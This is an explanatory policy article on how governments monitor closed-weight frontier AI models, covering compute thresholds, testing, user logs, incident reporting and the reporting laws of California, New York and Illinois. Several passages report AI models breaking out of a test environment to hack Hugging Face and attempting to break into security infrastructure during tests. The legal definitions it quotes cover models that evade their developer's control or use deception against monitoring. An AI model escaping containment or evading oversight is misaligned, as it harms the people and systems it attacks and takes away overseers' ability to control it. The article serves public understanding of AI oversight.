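# Government monitoring of closed-weight frontier AI models and the debate over domestic AI regulation

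## What is a closed-weight frontier model, and how can a government watch one?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. Most frontier models today are large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. They answer questions, write software, operate computers and look for security flaws. Only a few companies, most of them American, can afford to build them. These companies keep their best models on servers that everyone else reaches over the internet, so a government has to learn most of what such a model can do from its developer.

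### Training and weights

A language model is a very large mathematical function. It takes in text, cut into pieces called tokens (short words or parts of longer ones), and gives a probability for each token that might come next. These probabilities depend on the model's parameters, which are numbers that start out random. During training, the developer runs trillions of tokens through the model, compares each prediction with the token that actually followed, and shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. Later stages of training reward the model for useful answers or finished tasks. The model's weights are the values of its parameters when training ends.

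A model's weights are stored as a file. Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters, and the download is 1.56 terabytes (Simon Willison, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, 2026), which would fit on an external hard drive. Running the model takes far more expensive equipment, but anyone who has the file and the equipment can use it for whatever they like and train it further, for example to stop it refusing dangerous requests.

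The developer of a closed-weight model keeps that file, and others use the model only through the developer's service or a licensed host. Closed-weight models of November 2026 include OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Customers can also use Claude Fable 5.2 through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. That model led the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a widely cited independent ranking, that month with a score of 65, as PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported.

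An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, run and modify. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights on July 27, 2026, according to Lv (2026), in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*. That title uses "open-source" loosely. *What "Open-Weight AI" Means*, from the newsletter aicentral, points out that most developers of such models publish the weights but not the training data or training code.

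Chinese companies led in open-weight models for most of 2026, but the split between open and closed does not follow national borders. OpenAI has published the weights of gpt-oss, and Alibaba's Qwen4-Max is closed, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026).

A government's options for dealing with a model that worries it depend on who controls the weights. On June 12, 2026, the US government issued an export control order covering Anthropic's two most advanced models, and Anthropic switched both off for all users, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI launches most capable GPT model after delayed rollout* (2026). The government lifted the restrictions on one of them, Fable 5, a few weeks later, after Anthropic added safeguards. Nobody could switch off Kimi K3 for all users, because copies of it are on machines that Moonshot doesn't control.

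### Why laws count computation

Lawmakers who want to impose duties on frontier models need a way to identify them, preferably before anyone has measured what the models can do. Most have chosen a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a legal duty applies. Computation is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single piece of arithmetic such as an addition or a multiplication. The European Union's AI Act sets the threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP, while lawmakers in California and New York chose 10²⁶.

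The case for counting the arithmetic operations used in training rests on scaling laws, the finding that language models get better at prediction in a fairly regular way as developers use more computation to train them. A developer also has to plan its computation in advance, so it can give an estimate before training is finished.

The usual estimate needs only two numbers. For many large language models, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), training computation is about 6 × parameters × training tokens. The 6 arises because each parameter takes part in roughly two operations per token when the model makes its prediction, and in roughly four more when the training procedure works out how to correct it. Take an invented model with 300 billion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens:

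6 × (3 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The model's training compute is more than three times the European threshold and about a third of the American one. A trillion-parameter model trained on the same text would use 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations and exceed both.

A second way to get the figure matters more for monitoring because it requires no knowledge of the model. This method multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed, and the share of that speed they achieved. One of the European Commission's worked examples uses Nvidia's H100 chip, with a peak of 989 trillion operations per second, at 50% utilisation. At that rate, 10,000 chips would need about twelve weeks to train the invented model. Someone with only the data centre's records could therefore tell that a run of this size had taken place.

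The measure is rough even as a count of computation. The Commission accepts estimates within 30%, so a developer could report 8 × 10²⁴ in good faith for a model whose true figure is just over 10²⁵. What gets counted is also partly a matter of convention. If a developer has a model write 100 training examples and keeps the best ten, the total includes the computation used to write all 100, unless the examples are public. But in distillation, where a developer trains a model on another model's outputs to copy some of its abilities, the total excludes the computation that went into the original model, even though much of the new model's skill can come from that computation.

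Training compute is also "only a very imperfect proxy for risk," according to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), which recommends using it to pick out models that deserve a closer look, never to decide whether a model is safe. The researcher Sara Hooker goes further, arguing that compute thresholds may soon be obsolete. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), by Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, replies that she misjudges the purpose of the thresholds, which is to identify models for closer review.

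The reply seems right about harmless models that happen to be large, since a closer look will clear them. It is weaker for dangerous models that fall below the threshold, because they won't get that closer look. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 instead sets a classified threshold based on a model's cyber capabilities. This is a more direct measure of the danger, but someone has to test a model before anyone knows whether the order covers it.

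### Five places to look

A government can look for information at five points in a model's life. The points differ in what information is available and who holds it, and publishing the weights changes some of them much more than others.

| Where to look | What it can show | Who holds the information | If the model is open-weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training run and data centre | Number and type of chips, running time, and from these the training computation | Developer; owner of the data centre | Same as for a closed model |
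| Model inside the company, before release | Who uses it, for what, with which permissions and safeguards | Developer | Same, until the developer publishes the weights |
| Tests | Dangerous abilities; readiness to break rules | Developer; any outside tester it admits | Same before release; afterwards anyone can run tests without permission |
| User logs | Requests, answers, and actions the model takes | Developer or licensed host | Only where a company offers the model as a hosted service; nothing from private copies |
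| Incidents after release | The harm, and sometimes its cause | Victim; developer or host | Harm still visible, often with no log to link it to a model or a user |

Data-centre records show the size of a training run but little about the resulting model, and a government's records cover only data centres within its borders. Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* reported in July 2026 that Michael Kratsios, the White House's science policy chief, had claimed Moonshot trained Kimi on advanced Nvidia chips that were either smuggled into China or rented remotely in Thailand. If a senior official can't tell which, the US government evidently lacked clear information about the run.

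Tests come closest to showing what a government wants to know, but their value depends heavily on which version of the model the tester gets. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how the company tested GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026. Astra scored 100% on a benchmark that involves writing working attacks on known software flaws. OpenAI suspected that some of the answers were in the training data, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws.

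In another test, this one of conduct, OpenAI gave models very hard hacking tasks and a tempting opportunity to break into the surrounding security infrastructure instead of solving them. The older GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break in during 56% of runs, and Astra during none.

These are OpenAI's figures for its own model. An outsider could not easily have checked them through the public service, because OpenAI ran the second test without the safeguards that customers encounter. OpenAI says the ordinary version of Astra refuses 91.5% of the requests in a set designed to trick it into forbidden cyber work, so a government tester with an ordinary account would mostly be measuring refusals. To measure the model's underlying ability, the tester needs the developer to switch the safeguards off. With an open-weight model, the tester can try to remove them itself, so open models are easier to examine in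 this respect.

User logs exist because a hosted model runs on a provider's servers. OpenAI runs automatic filters on requests and on the model's reasoning and actions. These filters can stop a task midway, and accounts the company rates as higher risk face stricter limits. The company can therefore notice an attack while a customer is still preparing it. A government sees this information only if the company shares it. OpenAI did something similar in the summer of 2026, when it restricted GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners and, according to the Cyprus Mail, shared their details with the authorities.

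Logs are also the most sensitive of the five sources because they contain customers' private work, so an authority that reads them is monitoring people as well as a model. When a company runs an open-weight model on its own machines, no one else receives that data. This privacy attracts many buyers, but it also means the developer has no logs that an authority could request.

When an AI model causes harm, it is usually hard to connect the harm to its cause. The victim of a cyberattack knows that someone broke in, while the developer may hold the logs that show a model did it. Neither has all the facts until one tells the other. Duties to file incident reports are meant to address this problem. An incident report notifies an authority that a model has caused or nearly caused serious harm, or has escaped its limits. The European Commission interprets the duty in EU law as also covering serious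 security breaches at the developer, including theft of the model's weights and a model copying its own weights out of the developer's systems.

### Harm before release

The remaining point, the model inside the company, is the hardest to observe. In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), Joe Kwon and Stephen Casper, both at MIT, use the term "internal deployment" for a model that is already doing useful work, but only within the organisation that built it. They list several ways such a model differs from the one customers get. Staff may use a "helpful-only" version, which complies with any request. The model may have permission to read the company's code, change experimental code or start new training runs. Because no customer depends on a stable version, the developer can keep changing the model, so test results from one month may not apply to the model the next month.

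Outsiders can also learn about a released model because users complain about it, researchers probe it, and journalists and competitors write about it. They have none of these sources for an internal model, so they depend on what the company chooses to tell them. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear plants in the United States, where government inspectors work on site, and with drug companies, which must submit their trial plans to the regulator before testing begins.

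All this matters more if companies use their models internally before releasing them. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) argues that the most advanced systems will be used first inside the companies that develop them, and the timing of Astra's release is consistent with that. OpenAI told the news site Axios on August 7, 2026 that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in the model, the top danger level in its own safety policy, and that it had paused internal work that fell short of stricter security requirements (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). The first customers got access on September 3, so for almost four weeks at least, only OpenAI's staff and anyone else it had let in could use a model that might have critical capabilities.

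In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke out of their test environment during an internal evaluation and hacked into Hugging Face, the site where Moonshot and many others publish their weights. One was GPT-5.6 Sol. The other, according to Fortune (2026), was a model that OpenAI had neither released nor publicly named and has since deactivated.

Based on tests it ran afterwards, OpenAI says that the safeguards on its public service would have prevented the attack, which implies that the models were running without them. It then stopped part of its frontier training for two weeks to strengthen its defences. This one incident, known largely through the company's own account, shows that such events are possible, but not how common they are. A law whose duties begin on the day of release would not have applied to the unnamed model, which was never released.

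Companies have begun to publish some information about their internal use of models. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety document for its November models, lists a section on their internal deployment in its table of contents. But OpenAI published the card on November 17, the day the models went on sale, when much of that internal use had already happened.

Governments therefore face two questions. The first is what they can now see at each of the five points, and whether a developer can refuse to show it. The second is whether they should see more, or go as far as restricting what developers may do, while rival states compete for the same technology. Washington had to face both questions in the same week of July 2026. Transformer's briefing for that week led with official alarm at Kimi K3, which suggested that China might be catching up. The briefing also reported the Hugging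 Face attack and a bill in Congress that would let the government suspend a model's development if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

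## Where does monitoring end and regulation begin?

Monitoring gives a government information about a developer or its models, while regulation changes what the developer may do. For example, a company that has to publish its test results can still release the model the next day, unless it also has to wait for approval.

Lawyers use "regulation" more broadly to mean any binding rule, which includes a duty to report. The narrower sense is useful here because reporting and restriction attract different objections. Reporting takes staff time and may expose trade secrets, but only a power to hold a model back could make its developer lose months in a race with a rival.

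### Nine steps from disclosure to prohibition

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) describe a range of rules for AI developers. The mildest are transparency requirements. The most severe resemble the rules for nuclear power plants, with operating licences, continuous inspections and security clearances for staff. Ball later advised the Trump White House on AI, and Ramakrishnan teaches law at Yale.

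A hypothetical model called Heron can illustrate what lies between monitoring and regulation. Heron is a closed-weight model with a trillion parameters. Its training took 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, it is very good at finding software flaws, and its developer plans to launch it on March 1.

Under a public disclosure rule, the developer posts a summary of Heron's test results and its safety framework. The framework is a written policy on how the developer measures severe risks and what it does when a model reaches a stated danger level. California has required large developers to publish such frameworks since January 2026, the lawyer Jonathan Tam writes in *United States*.

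Confidential reports go to an authority rather than the public, so the developer can include details that would help an attacker or a competitor, such as the flaws Heron found or the list of staff who can copy its weights. The drawback is that outsiders cannot tell whether the authority reads the reports.

If Heron breaks out of its test environment in January, an incident-reporting duty that covers unreleased models requires the developer to tell the authority within a fixed time.

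In government testing, officials work with Heron directly, preferably with its safeguards off, and the developer's engineers answer their questions. The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does this under voluntary agreements. It focuses on cyber, biological and chemical risks, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) explains.

An independent auditor examines the company as well as the model to check whether the developer does what the law or its own safety framework requires. Tam writes that Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028.

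The steps so far only produce information. An agency with the power to order corrections can make the developer fix a particular fault by a deadline, such as a filter that users get around by splitting a forbidden request into harmless-looking parts.

Emergency suspension allows an agency or a court to halt a launch, or switch off a model already on sale, when danger is imminent. A draft bill that Anthropic has pitched to members of Congress would have a federal judge issue the order at the Commerce Department's request, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports*.

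Licensing forbids Heron until an authority approves it. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) considers requiring approval before training, before the developer publishes the weights, or before customers get access through the API, which connects their software to the model. It uses aircraft certification as one template. Under the paper's scheme, the developer would have to argue, before it starts building Heron, that the model will be safe to release.

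Prohibition involves no case-by-case decision. A law might forbid every model above some compute threshold, or forbid the infrastructure. In spring 2026 Maine's governor vetoed what would have been the first American moratorium on data centres, as Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* reported.

The table shows how each step would affect Heron's launch. The 30 days for testing is the longest period of early access that President Trump requested from developers in his June 2026 order, according to a summary on Mondaq. The other times are rough guesses.

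| Step | Effect on the March 1 launch | Who can stop the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Public disclosure | None; staff can write the documents during training | Only the developer |
| Confidential reporting | None, for the same reason | Only the developer |
| Incident report | None, unless the developer pauses to investigate | Only the developer |
| Government testing | Up to 30 days, so March 31 if tests start when Heron is otherwise ready | Only the developer |
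| Independent audit | None for a yearly audit; some weeks if every release needs one | Only the developer |
| Power to order corrections | As long as the repair takes | An agency, until the developer fixes the fault |
| Emergency suspension | None, unless someone invokes it; then days or weeks | An agency or a judge, by acting |
| Licensing | Possibly months | An agency, by refusing or by not deciding |
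| Prohibition | No launch | The legislature, in advance |

Monitoring therefore ends between the audit and the power to order corrections. Before that point, officials who discover that Heron can break into a power company's network can only warn people about it. The difference between suspension and licensing matters almost as much. Under a suspension power, Heron goes on sale unless the government gathers the evidence and acts, whereas an understaffed licensing agency can keep it off the market without making a decision.

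Governments don't have to take the steps in order. Britain's AI Security Institute tests frontier models, but according to *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, the country still lacks legal powers of access to models, independent verification, mandatory incident reports and a power to stop.

### Model, company or use

Any of these steps can apply to a model, a company or a use. A rule on models might cover any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, which includes Heron. A rule on companies would cover everything Heron's developer does, if the developer is big enough. A rule on uses might cover any bank that uses AI to decide on loans, whoever built the model.

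Early proposals mostly targeted the model, based on the scaling laws. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) adds that this approach put the burden on a few large companies rather than on users, but warns that the case for it weakens if developers gain less from scale than they used to. Some reports already suggested this was happening when the paper appeared.

Ball and Ramakrishnan want the company to be the main target of regulation. They begin with California's SB 1047, which would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million of computation to train. The governor vetoed it in September 2024. The same month, OpenAI released o1, which does better the longer it works on a question, and o1-mini, a much smaller version. The bill would almost certainly not have covered o1-mini, even though it beat many frontier models at coding.

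Counting the computation is also getting harder. Lawmakers would have to decide whether repeated work counts twice when a training run fails and restarts from an earlier point. They would also have to decide whether a successor to Heron counts if it stays under the threshold by using a more efficient design that Heron helped find. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that lawmakers could answer such questions, but they worry that two states would answer differently and that companies would arrange their training to stay below the threshold. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) also warns about such gaming and recommends including discarded branches and repeated work in the total.

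A rule triggered by dangerous capabilities, such as skill at hacking, would avoid the arithmetic. But developers would then have a reason not to look thoroughly for those capabilities, since finding one would give them new duties.

More fundamentally, they argue that many of the risks don't lie in any single model. A foreign government might steal an important training method. An unvetted employee might sabotage a safety system. A strong model without knowledge of pathogens might work with a weaker one that has it, and hundreds of small models, each under the threshold, might together do what one large model can. If the company dismissed half its security team, the danger would rise even if Heron's weights stayed the same.

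Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI regulation with the regulation of drugs and banks. Once a drug has left the factory, changes in the manufacturer's procedures rarely make it more dangerous, so regulators can approve drugs product by product. A bank's products can suddenly become risky if its internal processes fail, so much of financial regulation applies to the institution. Ball and Ramakrishnan think frontier AI developers are more like banks, because they keep changing their models and safeguards after customers start using them.

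Their sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion developing broadly capable AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Such a developer might have to report at regular intervals on new abilities in any model it is training, storing or running, and on major decisions in between. Nobody would need to settle whether an update to Heron makes it a new model. The reports would also cover Heron during the months when only staff can use it.

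Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, proposes a similar design for a different reason. She told Axios (*Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle*, 2026) that there would be pressure to finish tests quickly if they took place just before a release, and that unreleased models can leak or be misused internally. She suggests assessing each company's most capable models regularly, perhaps every quarter.

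One objection is that a developer could spread its spending over several subsidiaries so that none reaches $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already treat companies under common control as one, and that the split would be obvious because there are only five to ten American firms at the frontier.

Cheap imitation is a bigger problem for Ball and Ramakrishnan. A small firm might copy much of Heron's hacking skill by distillation without coming near the trigger, and people who download an open-weight model may have spent nothing on research. The two concede that they have no very good answer for dangerous systems behind the frontier. They suggest making infrastructure harder to attack, and perhaps creating a separate regime if only a manageable number of firms build such systems.

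Rules on companies also aren't enough for the most severe measures. A suspension order has to identify what must stop, and the government's export control order of June 2026 named two models. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) seems right that a rule's trigger should depend on its purpose. Test results suit a rule against the misuse of a particular dangerous skill, and the number of commercial users suits a rule about society's dependence on one model.

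Supporters of regulating how AI is used think developers should be free to experiment and the law should apply where someone might get hurt. Their view also has merit because a developer probably can't predict how its model's risks differ between a bank in Frankfurt and one in London, as *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) observes. The banks are better placed to find out.

Against this, Ball and Ramakrishnan cite HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill that would have required risk plans and impact assessments from larger businesses whose AI systems materially affected people's access to jobs, loans, insurance and other services. It defined a decision so broadly that an employer advertising a job on social media might have needed an assessment, because an algorithm chose who saw the advertisement. Rules on uses can therefore burden far more businesses than rules on developers do. Rules on uses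 also come too late for some dangers. If Heron learned during training to deceive people, the bank that uses it has little chance of noticing.

*From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) treats rules for frontier developers as a complement to rules on uses. This division is probably sensible, because a bank can check whether its loan decisions are fair but not whether someone has stolen Heron's weights.

### What broader AI regulation covers

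Much AI regulation has little to do with monitoring frontier models. American lawyers interviewed in Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026) counted more than 1,800 AI-related bills in 46 state legislatures by July 2026. The laws they list cover recruitment, privacy, deepfakes and chatbots, among other things.

Illinois has a law of this broader kind. Since January 2026, its Human Rights Act has barred employers from using AI in ways that have the effect of discriminating against protected groups in decisions such as hiring, promotion and dismissal. The employer is responsible regardless of the size of the model behind its software. CAISI could know everything about Heron's hacking skill without knowing that a warehouse company's recruitment tool, built on Heron, rejects older applicants.

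Companion chatbots, which people use as friends or partners, raise questions about children that a test for cyber capabilities won't answer. Transformer reported that a Senate committee voted unanimously in spring 2026 for a bill to bar minors from using them. Copyright law governs whether a developer may train on a novelist's books without paying.

Under liability law, courts decide who pays for harm after it has happened, and they can hear such cases even if no regulator has ever examined the model. Transformer reported that seven families had sued OpenAI, alleging that it failed to tell the authorities about a school shooter's violent conversations with ChatGPT.

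These differences in scope matter in an argument about national competition. In 2026 the US Justice Department joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, as the law firm Pillsbury noted. Evidence that a discrimination law burdens thousands of employers is of little use for estimating what a reporting duty would cost five to ten AI developers.

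### Pressure without a power to refuse

A government can slow or shape a release without legal power to forbid it, even if it only requires the developer to publish a report on its tests. Suppose Heron's developer discloses that Heron helped testers break into a copy of a hospital's network but launches it anyway, and a criminal then uses Heron against a real hospital. The hospital's lawyers will cite the report as proof that the developer foresaw the danger. The developer could also be sued for deceiving customers if its safety framework contains a false claim. These risks give the developer a reason to delay the launch or, less usefully, to run fewer tests and describe them vaguely.

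Voluntary testing can delay a launch more directly. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reported that OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6 to vetted partners from June 26, 2026, at the request of the Trump administration, and that the government cleared the first customers. CAISI ran further tests, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. The general launch followed on July 9, thirteen days after the preview began. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) called this a green light from the administration, but a White House official disputed the description: "No such permission is required or granted."

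A government that buys models has another kind of leverage. In spring 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its models on classified work for "any lawful governmental purpose", the terms that OpenAI and xAI had already accepted, according to Transformer. Anthropic had clashed with the Pentagon over restrictions on use in its own contract, as Ball recounts in an interview with Persuasion. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which can shut a supplier out of defence work. The dispute didn't change what Anthropic could legally release, but it showed other developers that they risked the same label if they refused the Pentagon's terms.

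Defenders of the administration's approach reply that pressure does not amount to licensing, which requires that an official can legally refuse a release and that releasing anyway breaks the law. The June 2026 order expressly does not authorise such a requirement. In the defenders' view, OpenAI waited because it thought cooperation was in its interest. Even Transformer, which thinks the improvised approach is poor, accepts that Anthropic could in theory have ignored a White House request that spring to stop widening access to Mythos, its most powerful model.

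What happened to Anthropic's Fable 5 makes the reply less convincing. Anthropic released the model in June without explicit approval. The export control order that followed barred only foreign nationals from using it, but Anthropic couldn't tell which users were foreign, so it shut the model down for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig describes the order as the first known American use of export-control powers of this kind. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reported that Anthropic had to accept the Commerce Secretary's conditions before the model could return. Washington had no licensing system that month, but export law had given it something close to the legal power to suspend a model in an emergency and order corrections.

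Ball, by then out of government, wrote in Hyperdimensional's *Leviathan Waking* that frontier developers now need the government's explicit agreement in practice, whatever the order says. He added that the legal difference still matters, because when the US Food and Drug Administration refuses a drug, a statute limits its reasons, the agency has to explain in writing what is wrong, and the manufacturer can appeal, eventually to the courts. Anthropic asked for similar protections when it switched Fable off, saying the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process "grounded in technical facts." A formal licensing requirement would give officials more power than they claimed over GPT-5.6, but it could also give a developer a deadline, published criteria and a right of appeal, none of which OpenAI had in June.

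## What must developers report under American state law?

Three states impose most of the reporting requirements that frontier developers face under American law. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act) and most of Illinois's SB 315 take effect on January 1, 2027. None of these laws lets an official block a model's release for being too dangerous, so all three count as monitoring.

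The laws are alike because the later ones borrowed from California's. Governor Hochul of New York signed the first version of the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a negotiated replacement on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Gluck's *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act* (2026) explains that the changes brought it closer to SB 53. Dunne (2026) suspects that the states coordinated all three laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the result as effectively a national standard, because the companies concerned operate across the country.

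### Which companies have to report

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total. If a developer uses 9 × 10²⁵ operations on the original training run and another 2 × 10²⁵ on teaching the model to use a computer, the model passes the threshold during the later stage. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts a training run that it intends to exceed the threshold, so some duties can apply before the model is finished.

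Most of the heavier duties fall only on a "large frontier developer", defined as one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. An earlier draft set the threshold at $100 million, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Revenue is an odd measure for this industry, because a new laboratory that has raised $5 billion from investors but sells nothing yet is not "large", even if it trains the most capable model in the world. Ball and Ramakrishnan's threshold of $1 billion in development spending would cover it.

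Smaller frontier developers still have to report incidents and publish a short document with each new model. But the penalty clauses in California and New York name only large developers, so a smaller one that failed to report an incident would break the law without risking the fine.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* applies only to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York State" and exempts academic research at the state's universities. California's SB 53 has no such territorial limit, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by January 1, 2027, whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a large developer.

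### What counts as a catastrophe, and as an incident

Two definitions determine most of what the authorities will learn. California and New York word both almost identically, and Dunne reports that Illinois shares them.

A catastrophic risk is "a foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work with a frontier model will "materially contribute" to a disaster of a certain size. The disaster must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The model must also do at least one of these things:

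- give "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision";
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The second item excludes much cybercrime. If a criminal directs Heron, the hypothetical model from the last section, through each stage of a power grid attack that causes $2 billion of damage, the damage may not count because a human supervised the attack. The definition also excludes lawful activity of the federal government. SB 53 goes further and does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract, which could matter for classified military work.

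Developers have to report a "critical safety incident", which means any of the following:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, "that results in death or bodily injury";
- "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk";
- "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury";
- a model's use of "deceptive techniques" to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

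Only the deception clause applies when no harm has occurred. If foreign spies copied Heron's weights, the developer would have no duty under these clauses to tell California until someone got hurt, whereas the European Commission reads EU law as requiring a report of such a theft. In the final amendments, California's legislators narrowed some incident categories to cases that result in harm, according to the Assembly committee's analysis.

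The definition seems too narrow for its purpose. The legislature found that timely incident reports keep the authorities informed of "ongoing and emerging risks", and a risk that has already injured someone is no longer merely emerging. There is still a reasonable case for the narrowing, because developers test models on hacking and escape all the time, and an office that received a notice about every odd result might miss the serious ones.

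### The three laws compared

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; safety framework and audit duties from January 1, 2028 |
| Compute threshold | More than 10²⁶ operations | Same, for models with a link to New York | Same scope, according to Dunne |
| Large developer | Revenue above $500 million | Same | Same |
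| Published with each new model | Transparency report; large developers add summaries of their risk assessments | Same | Transparency report and risk summaries |
| Published by large developers at other times | Safety framework, reviewed yearly | Same | Safety framework; audit summary and redacted audit report |
| Office that receives confidential reports | Office of Emergency Services | An office within the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; the Attorney General also receives incident reports |
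| Deadline for incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Models in internal use | Summary of risk assessments every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets | Same, but the office must agree to another schedule | Regular summaries of risk assessments |
| Whistleblower protection | For staff who deal with the risk of critical incidents | None in the Act | Yes |
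| Independent audit | Voluntary scheme (SB 813) | None | Yearly from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Enforcer | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General |

The Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) lists the offices and deadlines for Illinois. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) covers the revenue threshold for audits, the penalties and who enforces the law.

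### What the public sees

The main public document is the safety framework. In California, a large developer's framework must describe how the company approaches ten matters, including how it decides that a model has dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it then applies, how it protects unreleased weights from theft, and how it manages risks from internal use of its models. New York's list is the same, but a developer there must describe "in detail" how it "handles" them, which gives the state slightly stronger grounds to challenge a vague document.

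Both states fine a company that doesn't follow the framework it has written, but neither sets a safety standard that a model has to meet. Heron's developer would break the law by selling a model above a certain hacking score only if it had promised not to. The states can therefore enforce commitments that used to be voluntary, but cautious company lawyers now have a reason to remove the precise ones. A company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, so outsiders can at least see the removal.

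Frontier developers must also publish a transparency report for each new or substantially modified model. Every report must include basics such as the release date, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results, and state how far outside evaluators took part. A system card can serve as the report. The report is due "before, or concurrently with" deployment, so OpenAI met the deadline by publishing its GPT-6.2 card on the day the models went on sale, although this gave the public no time to read it beforehand.

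Developers may redact passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. They must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

### What only the authorities see

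The transparency report comes too late for a model that is still used only inside the company, so California and New York rely on confidential summaries during that period. A large developer must send the state a summary of any assessment it makes of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. These provisions do not give the state a right to examine the model or demand a particular test.

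Three months is also a long time in the AI industry. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to its first customers less than four weeks after warning about the model's cyber capabilities, and a period of internal use that short can begin and end between two summaries.

Both states exempt incident reports and internal-use summaries from their public records laws. New York's exemption for the summaries cites section 1421 of the Act, although the duty to send them is in section 1422. This looks like a drafting error, but someone seeking the documents could try to use it. The public will get yearly digests of reported incidents with the names removed. California's first digest is due on January 1, 2027, according to California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, and New York's is due a year later.

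New York adds a form of registration. The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement names the company's main owners and three people who will answer officials' questions. The company must renew it every two years, or sooner if the model's ownership or the information in the statement changes, and pay a share of the office's running costs. This resembles a licence, but the provision does not make the right to operate depend on an official's opinion of the model. The office can decide what else the statement must contain, so New York could ask for more information without a new statute.

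California and New York both allow for a federal reporting system. If the state office finds that a federal system is at least roughly as strict as the state's, it can let developers comply with the federal one instead, though developers would still have to send New York a copy of each incident report. California's SB 53 also does not apply where federal law preempts it, and some members of Congress want to pass a law that would do so.

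### Employees and fines

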